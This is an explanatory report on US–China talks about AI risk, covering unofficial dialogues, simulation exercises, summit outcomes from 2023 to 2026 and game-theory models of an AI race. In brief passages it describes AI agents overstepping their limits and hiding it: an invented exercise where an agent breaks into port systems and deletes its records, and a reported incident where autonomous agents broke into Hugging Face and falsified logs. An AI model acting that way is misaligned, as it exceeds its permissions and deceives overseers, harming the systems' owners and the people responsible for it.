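# US–China dialogue on AI risk and the use of simulation exercises

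## The basic terms and the argument for simulation exercises

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and compete for first place. Their governments have talked on and off about the dangers of AI since 2023, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject again in 2026. Experts and former officials from the two countries have met more steadily, mostly in private. At some of those meetings they have played through imagined crises together, such as one that begins when an AI-guided weapon goes off by accident. Supporters of these exercises hope that participants will come to see the danger the same way, which would make it easier for governments to agree.

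These dangers include the hacking of infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that slip out of control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points out that a model from either country can do such harm anywhere. An accident may also look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government would assure the second that it had not attacked on purpose. So the two rivals have a reason to talk even though they distrust each other. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says in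 Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that those talks are based on mutual interest rather than trust.

### Official and unofficial talks

Track 1 dialogue means official talks between governments. Track 2 dialogue means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* adds Track 1.5, in which serving officials meet with outside experts but speak only for themselves.

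Only Track 1 talks can produce a promise that binds a state or set up a hotline staffed by duty officers. But officials keep to their instructions because the other side may treat any remark as an official position, and the talks can break down when the wider relationship worsens.

Participants in Track 2 usually know their governments' positions but do not have to defend them. They can admit doubt, or float a proposal and drop it, and if the same people keep attending, they may build some trust in one another over the years. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman describes Track 2 as a place for exploring ideas, not policies. He says it leaves governments "total deniability" and grants that it can never claim better access than Track 1. Deniability lets participants speak freely, but it also leaves governments free to ignore what they say.

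Some security officials also worry about leaks. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two kinds. A participant may pass on know-how that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or may reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Guest and Williams recommend topics that carry little of either risk, such as lessons companies have learned from assessing models before release.

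### What happens in an exercise

A simulation exercise is a structured role-play of an imagined situation. The term covers tabletop exercises, wargames and crisis simulations, though specialists disagree about the boundaries between them. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider define wargames as "human players, immersed in scenarios, bounded by rules, and motivated by consequence-based outcomes" (quoted in Tecott 2022, *Article Review 157*). This definition excludes computer simulations without human players but does not require a wargame to involve war. Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, conceded in an interview with the institution that this academic definition "in no way corresponds" to historical usage, which ranges from board games to officials talking round a table.

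Most exercises follow similar stages. The designers write a scenario, which is the players' starting situation, and assign roles such as head of government, defence minister or director of an AI company. The players then make moves, deciding, usually as a team, what their side does next. A facilitator, or a control team in large exercises, decides what follows from the moves and presents the players with the changed situation. Wargamers call this adjudication. In the Sigma games about Vietnam, which some of the most senior American officials played in 1964, the control team had to rule on how well strategic bombing worked and how the American public reacted to the war, as Schneider told the Hoover Institution. After some rounds, everybody steps out of role and discusses what they did and why.

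In an invented example, five Americans and five Chinese form two mixed teams, which govern the fictional states of Norland and Sudland. An AI agent that a Norland company is testing has got into the computers of Sudland's largest port, and the cranes have stopped. Norland's team does not know whose agent it is and decides to investigate before saying anything. Sudland's team waits six hours, hears nothing and orders its navy to sea. The facilitator rules that Sudland's investigators have traced the agent to Norland, and that the agent had deleted its own records. Norland's team sends a message saying this was an accident. Sudland's team does not believe it and cuts Norland's companies off from its networks.

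Afterwards, the Norland players explain that they kept silent because they had nothing reliable to report, and the Sudland players say they took the silence for guilt. Nobody had wanted a confrontation, and several players now think the two states should have agreed beforehand to send a notice within the hour, even one that said only "we are looking into it".

This would be a joint exercise, with both American and Chinese players. In other exercises, players from one country play both sides, so some of them have to guess how the absent side thinks.

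### Four things that people call an agreement

If the players went home and persuaded their governments, the governments might be said to have "agreed", but press reports and officials use that word for at least four different things.

They may mean only a shared view, in which both sides describe a danger in the same way but neither promises anything. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that official talks should aim for roughly this kind of understanding, covering a short list of risks and technical methods against them, without a treaty or even shared norms.

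They may mean a leader's statement, such as the one in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Public accounts of such statements can also differ. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi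 called on both countries to keep AI under human control, which is broader and does not mention the military.

A working procedure sets out who does what, and when. In September 2026 the two governments promised to create one, a channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo lists what is needed to turn that promise into a working procedure: each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, the two must agree how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other, and technical staff must run the channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also propose shared definitions, a routine exchange of information and a joint review after each incident.

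Finally, "agreement" can mean a binding commitment, in which a government accepts a limit on its own conduct and is held accountable for breaking it. Arms-control treaties are the usual model. They commonly include verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that such a treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

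In diplomacy, a confidence-building measure is a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side. It need not restrict what either side builds. It can be a working procedure, such as an arrangement to notify the other government of accidents, or something closer to a written record of a shared view, such as a glossary.

### Common understanding

Common understanding means that both sides hold the same view of a risk and each knows that the other holds it.

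For example, two rival navies might test similar targeting software and each secretly find that it mistakes fishing boats for warships in fog. Both would rather wait a year and repair it, but neither knows that the other has found the fault. When each sees the other buying the software in quantity, it concludes that its rival has missed the fault or does not mind it. Each then puts the software into service early to avoid being left without it.

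If the first navy sends its test report to the second, the second learns that the first has found the fault. But until the second replies, the first cannot tell whether the second has found it too, or even whether it believes the report. A one-way warning, however accurate, is therefore not enough for common understanding.

Chris Meserole, who helped found the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes something close to this happening among experts. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public panel, he said that if each side believes the other does not understand how AI systems fail, both have an incentive to rush and cut corners on safety. Before the first rounds, the two teams exchanged memos, some of which explained how each understood those failures.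 Meserole thinks these memos were among the most useful because they removed the excuse that the other side did not understand the technology. This is one participant's recollection of what experts believed about one another, and it does not show that the two countries' defence ministries changed their minds.

The same distinction helps interpret claims about governments. When Singer writes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", he is referring to the first half of the definition. The official conversation he calls for, in which both sides tell each other that those risks are real, would satisfy the second half.

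### The argument in four premises

The argument for simulation exercises has four premises, which link mistaken beliefs to agreement. It holds only if all four are true, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next, so each needs to be tested separately.

1. Mistaken beliefs, about the other side or about the danger, partly drive the race. A race in this sense is competition in which each side speeds up, or takes less care, because it fears that the other will get ahead. The belief at fault may concern a rival's strength: Guest and Williams suggest that racing could be particularly intense where countries overestimate what their rivals can do. It may concern motives. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as a trap.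 Or it may concern the technology itself. The same article reports, from four people who were there, that Chinese delegates at the official talks of 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Not every suspicion is a mistake, of course, and the premise covers only those that are.

2. Exercises correct such beliefs. Schneider, who has designed scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, explained on the Brookings panel how this is supposed to happen. A scenario gets people away from their scripts. She writes hers so that either country could have caused the accident, which spares the players from having to defend their own, and when the experts meet in person she can put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The choice of scenario is informative too, since each side proposes the dangers that it fears most, and play brings out where the two misread each other.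 A former American official gives an example in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In one role-play an algorithm's error killed a pilot from the other country, and the players soon recognised that nobody would believe it was an accident. He called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had until then preferred to discuss general principles. The judgement is an American's, about what his counterparts learned.

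3. What the players learn reaches those who decide. Most players in a Track 2 dialogue hold no office, so somebody has to carry the lesson to people who do. USIP uses the word "transfer" for this and mentions confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles as ways to do it. The former official in the DefenseScoop article describes debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hopes that the Chinese participants do likewise. His team also met Pentagon officials before the 2024 session in Thailand and had arranged to see them again after it. To reach a decision-maker has to mean more than to inform him, though. Members of Lyndon Johnson's cabinet and his military chiefs played the Sigma games themselves, saw gradual escalation fail in them, and by Schneider's account to the Hoover Institution went on to recommend it anyway.

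4. Shared beliefs are enough to make agreement possible. Once both governments see a danger alike, and each knows that the other does, neither has to hurry for fear of the other's carelessness, and their diplomats can write down what both already want. Much hangs on the word "enough". It leaves no separate part for verification, for interests that really do conflict, or for opposition at home. How bold the premise is also depends on the kind of agreement in view. A statement like the one in Lima takes little beyond shared belief, because each side meant to keep humans in control whatever the other did. A binding limit on AI development would oblige each government to give up something it might want, and to rely on the other to do the same.

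## What the two governments have discussed and agreed since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in at least five meetings, and officials held at least two rounds of talks about it. Each government usually publishes its own summary of such meetings, called a readout. A statement that appears in both readouts is good evidence that the two sides agreed on it, but a statement in only one is that government's claim about the other. Some of the "agreements" reported in 2026 are supported only by such a claim.

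The table sorts the outcomes by the four senses of agreement: a shared view, a leader's statement, a working procedure and a binding commitment. No meeting has produced a binding commitment.

| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI | Sense of "agreement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, San Francisco | Decision to hold government talks | None of the four, only a decision to talk |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, separate readouts | A shared view, in very general terms |
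| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leader's statement |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi, Busan | Trade deal with nothing on AI risk among its leading terms | None |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Decision to restart government talks | None of the four, only a decision to talk |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue and a promised incident channel | Working procedure, promised but not yet worked out |
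| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans to take part in military decisions (American account); Xi's call for human control of AI (Chinese account) | Leader's statement, on the American account only |

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the meeting was chaired by Yang Tao, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council. Yang's delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator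 and the office of the Central Commission for Foreign Affairs. The American delegation included people from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on advanced chips.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from these line-ups that the two governments had different aims. China put diplomats who manage relations with the United States in charge and gave only supporting roles to the agencies that usually negotiate technical rules for AI. Geopolitechs takes this to mean that the Chinese government wanted the dialogue mainly to support the wider relationship, as climate talks had. The Americans put security officials in charge and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk.

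The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American "restrictions and suppression" of their AI industry, meaning mainly chip controls, and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The Americans did not endorse a central role for the UN.

The two readouts have little in common, though both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks and promised to carry out what their presidents had decided in San Francisco. They issued no joint statement and announced no shared project or date for a second meeting. Geopolitechs says that a calm discussion had some value in itself when relations were so tense. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, later called the meeting "shambolic". Both assessments can be right, because the discussion could be calm even though one delegation came prepared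 to discuss the technology's dangers and the other to discuss access to it.

The Geneva talks only partly support the argument about mistaken beliefs. The Chinese delegates who reportedly treated runaway AI as almost theoretical may well have held a mistaken belief that a good exercise could have shaken. But they were right that the American government restricts the sale of advanced chips to keep China from catching up. Playing through a crisis together might help Chinese officials understand why, but they would still object.

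### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in November 2024, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs attributes nearly the same sentence to the White House and says this was the first time that leaders of the two countries had formally ruled out nuclear strikes decided by AI. A Chinese university and the American government thus both report the sentence as a joint position.

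The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not itself mention AI. That decision is the last step in a long process. By then, software may have judged that a missile is on its way, estimated where it will land and ranked the possible replies. A president who accepts all of that within five minutes is still in control under the sentence's wording. The sentence also gives neither government a way to check what the other has built into its command systems.

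Chinese experts have treated it as a starting point. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises proposals by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who would bring in Britain, France and Russia and add detailed operational rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he thinks the two governments would have to agree on red lines within those systems.

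AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement, while others credit unofficial talks. The order of events fits either account. The Chinese readout of the Geneva talks, as Pakistan Today reported it, contains nothing about nuclear weapons, which counts against the Geneva account, although governments often leave their most sensitive subjects out of readouts.

### The gap, and the meeting in Busan

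Officials had planned a second round of talks after Geneva. According to Fudan University, it never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the dialogue came to a standstill. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks. The administration's negotiations with China over AI dealt mostly with chips and computing power.

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they struck a trade deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet on the meeting, opens with Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths and other minerals, and end retaliation against American chipmakers. The terms on minerals and chips affect the AI industry, which needs both, but none of these commitments addresses AI risk.

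Trade negotiators remained in charge of the follow-up to the Busan deal. In December 2025 Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, discussed how to carry out the deal in a video call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). At the time the chipmaker Nvidia was lobbying in Washington for permission to sell more advanced chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he did not know whether China would accept the H200, the chip on offer.

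The AI talks later moved to the same channel. He Lifeng and Bessent, rather than security officials or diplomats, led the talks of September 2026. According to Fudan University, Bessent had this role because David Sacks, who had run AI policy in the White House, moved to an advisory post in March 2026, and because the trade teams had already been discussing AI before the Beijing summit. The arrangement probably helps because the two men speak often and have their presidents' attention. But it also means that AI is negotiated alongside tariffs, soybeans and chips, so either side can hold back on one subject to gain on another.

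Meanwhile, according to AI Safety China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for official talks to resume. A month later in Munich, it reports, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants. The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and with benefits for businesses and consumers. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had not formally announced an AI dialogue when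 Guo spoke. Trump and Bessent confirmed it only loosely, in television interviews.

Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but also that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing. He was describing the logic of the AI race, in which competition itself makes restraint difficult, however well the two sides understand each other. He did not say that the Chinese were careless or that he doubted the danger.

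Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". As Fudan University points out, this makes criminals and terrorists the problem, and neither government has to discuss its own military or intelligence use of AI. It is an easier place to start because neither side has to give anything up. But Bessent also told Reuters that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world, and Chinese experts had already said they would refuse something similar. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts quoted by AI Safety China, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" safety rules that the United States had defined alone.

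China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could cover more than terrorism. The most specific list of proposals came from outside government, from Xiao Qian, a well-placed Chinese expert at Tsinghua University. He called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on testing, a shared terminology, a way to communicate about incidents, and "joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI-related risks". Neither government has announced that it will hold such an exercise.

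A new AI model may have prompted the two governments to resume talks in May 2026, after a two-year gap. Bessent told CNBC that the leading American models were gaining power quickly and spoke of a sudden jump with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an established foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos as an example when it argued that AI risks had become global. If these statements reflect what moved the two governments, Mythos did more than any meeting to bring their views of the danger closer. The evidence is thin, because officials seldom explain publicly what changed their minds.

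Their views of each other did not obviously converge. Bessent argued that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Chinese partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side can find figures to support its view. Fudan University cites a lead of only 2.7 percent for the best American model over the best Chinese one on Arena, a public ranking, in March 2026, but also private investment in the United States about 23 times China's. Both governments are inclined to see the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, so neither has much reason to propose talks.

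Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the summit. In the event they took about four months.

### Washington, September 2026

Over the weekend before Xi's state visit, He Lifeng and Bessent led their teams in economic and trade consultations that included AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

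One such incident had already happened in July, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. VOA mentions this episode and an Australian announcement that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Both were concrete examples of runaway AI, which Chinese officials had considered too theoretical to discuss in Geneva.

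The political mood was less favourable. Prominent industry figures, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for tighter control of the most advanced AI. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese state media treated Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" to give the United States the advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These accusations contradict each other, and they are perhaps the clearest public example of the mistaken beliefs about motives that the argument for exercises relies on.

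The presidents nevertheless made announcements that covered AI. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, as Xi's visit ended, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
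|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

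Apart from the name, the two passages match almost phrase for phrase, so the negotiators probably agreed on the wording together. This makes the September agreement the best documented of those reached under Trump. According to both passages, there will be a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

The passages contain little, however. They give the exchange of views as the dialogue's only purpose and place no limit on what either country may build or use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested that the current relationship may not allow much more. In remarks reported by VOA, he said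 that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

#### The dispute over the name

Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and has begun to call the technology "super intelligence", a name his administration uses for AI in general. In the technical literature, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said in a statement quoted by Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". This does not commit China to using the term, and the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout.

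The difference in names may not matter in practice, because both refer to the same talks. It could matter if a serious incident involved a fairly ordinary model and one government argued that the model was not "super intelligence" and the incident therefore fell outside the channel. There is no sign that either government intends such a reading. The White House's report of agreement went further than anything the Chinese side has said in public, and the same thing happened again in Shenzhen.

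#### What each side thinks the dialogue is for

A larger disagreement emerged within days. In a post quoted by Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the dialogue was "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and that the UN should have a central role in governing the technology. Yeni Şafak reported his remarks in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

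The two governments had taken the same positions in Geneva in 2024, though the American side was then only cautious about the UN. By 2026 the American position had hardened, while the Chinese position had hardly changed. The two sides disagree even though each understands what the other wants. American officials want to keep rules for AI out of bodies where many states have a vote. Chinese officials want those bodies to set the rules, rather than a small group of countries led by the United States.

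The two governments can still cooperate on incidents, since they can warn each other about a runaway agent without agreeing about the UN. On the specific dangers, Bessent has moved closer to the broader agenda that Chinese experts proposed in May. According to Yeni Şafak, he said that future rounds might take up uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

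### The weeks before Shenzhen

Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, set out the American aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the first premise of the argument for exercises. But he warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He seems to regard misunderstanding as one of several dangers, and the only one that talks can remedy.

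Events on 16 November, three days before the summit, bore out his warning. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including access through rented computing power in data centres abroad. On the same day, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). Mao did not say whether the agreement would affect the summit, only that the two sides were in touch about the meeting.

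### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour alongside the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three people or offices have publicly described what the two leaders said about AI, and each describes something different.

Bessent gave his account to CNBC the next day, after returning to the United States. He counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements and described it in three ways, all quoted by AsiaOne: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

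These are three different rules. Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses each target and releases each weapon without human approval. This satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation, but it violates the first because the software made many military decisions alone. Whether it satisfies the middle version depends on whether a single strike counts as a major action. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have weighed each phrase, but a military planner would need to know which version the presidents had in mind.

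The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), appears on the Chinese government's website. It reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It attributes this statement only to Xi, reports no reply from Trump on the subject, and does not mention military decisions. The only agreement it reports is that both sides will draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and it does not indicate whether the plan will include AI.

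Xi's sentence would cover an agent escaping from a company's test system, which is not a military matter. But Xi was saying what the two countries should do, whereas Bessent described a rule they had already accepted.

Trump gave a third version at the White House on 20 November. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", he told reporters, according to the American public radio report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026). Nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. KJZZ concludes that the trip mainly produced agreements to keep talking, rather than substantive changes.

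None of the three accounts quotes a joint text. Rediff (2026) prints Bessent's version and Xinhua's one after the other. Both sides' accounts support only that the presidents discussed AI and that both favour human control in some form. The Lima statement went further, because the American and Chinese accounts of it agree that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's description is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding would be much wider, since it would extend to conventional war, but so far only the American side has described it that way.

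The gap may have an innocent explanation. Xinhua's summit reports are brief and tend to feature Xi's own words, and Chinese officials may prefer to confirm a military commitment later or through their defence ministry. Bessent may also have understood a general remark by Xi about human control as a military rule. The two governments would then have different beliefs about what they had agreed, which is the kind of misunderstanding Bessent said the dialogue should prevent.

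On the day of the meeting, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump Hails US Economic Boom, Rejects Global AI Curbs*. The Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes more of the passage, in which Trump also called for caution because the technology, though almost entirely positive, had some negative sides. His speech and his promise of joint guardrails are consistent if he objects to multilateral rules but accepts bilateral ones. Kratsios had taken much the same line in September. That position would leave the Chinese government to choose between a bilateral arrangement with the United States and the UN-centred system it has asked for since Geneva, or to pursue both, as it seems to be doing.

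### The November round and the Miami summit

According to the September texts, another round of the dialogue would take place in November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gives the date as 27 November and says that both sides had confirmed it. The two sides were preparing through the trade consultations, and their teams were still settling the agenda, topics and participants, partly in person and partly online. The report came out before the session, so it does not cover whether the talks took place, who attended or what they achieved.

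Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight weeks after agreeing on the incident channel. The two governments had not yet settled its details, according to Veja, which expected them to do so within days.

The presidents plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, at the summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The G20 is unlikely to do much about AI. Stan reports that the United States, which chairs the group in 2026, has asked it not to govern the technology. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the Americans were emptying the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents.

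Trade is the known topic of their Miami meeting. AsiaOne expects the meeting to cover the final tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the newspaper that farm goods are an easier subject than AI or chips, and that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy.

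## What an AI race is, and when talking can change it

Two companies sell translation software to the same customers. In ordinary competition, each tests its product as thoroughly as it would without a rival, because customers abandon a program that makes mistakes. The competition becomes a race if one company starts skipping tests for fear that the other will reach the market first. The first premise of the argument for simulation exercises is that mistaken beliefs cause some of this fear between the United States and China.

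An arms build-up is different again, because two states can add to their arsenals for decades, each answering the other's purchases, and still test every weapon properly. On the Brookings panel of January 2025, Chris Meserole described how each side's build-up drives the other's and, at the extreme, leads to a war that neither wanted. Jacquelyn Schneider reserved the term "arms race" for technology that makes states less sure of one another's intentions or makes attack more attractive, and medical AI does neither. When an audience member asked whether the United States and China were destined for an arms race, Meserole replied that this depended on the definition, and that each side's beliefs about the other's aims matter more.

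Qi Haotian, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), is less hopeful about changing beliefs. He writes that each military feels pressure from the other's new AI systems and spends at least as much to catch up, so both may "win the race but lose security". Political scientists call it a security dilemma when two states that want only to protect themselves frighten each other by arming. Qi thinks the AI case is worse, because each country also hopes to use the technology to change things in its own favour. If he is right, some of each side's suspicion is accurate, and no exercise could correct it.

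### When trust is enough

Suppose two governments are each deciding how to introduce a new AI system. Each can be careful and finish every safety test, or be fast and skip some. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to the government making the choice.

| Its own choice | The other is careful | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both governments prefer being careful together, which gives each a payoff of 4, to being fast together, which gives each 2. The outcome depends on what a government gains by going fast alone.

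If it gains 3, the two are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be too. Let *p* be the probability one government assigns to the other being careful. Care is then worth 4*p* on average, and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is therefore at least as good as speed when *p* is at least two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 50 percent goes fast, because speed averages 2.5 and care averages 2. At 80 percent it is careful, because care averages 3.2 and speed averages 2.8.

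If going fast alone brings 5, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Going fast is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from taking care for every possible *p*. Even a government that is certain the other will take care does better by going fast, since it gets 5 instead of 4. The two might still settle on mutual care if each could verify what the other was doing and punish cheating.

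In an assurance game, talking can help by raising each government's trust that the other will not go fast, say from 50 to 80 percent. Both need that trust, because a government that knows its rival expects it to go fast should expect the rival to go fast too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, talking can help only by changing what the governments think speed is worth. If both become convinced that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, the payoff for going fast while the other goes slow may fall from 5 to 3. That would put them in an assurance game, where trust begins to matter. Convincing only one government doesn't change the outcome, because the other still values that payoff at 5 and goes fast regardless. The first then has to go fast too, to get 2 instead of 0.

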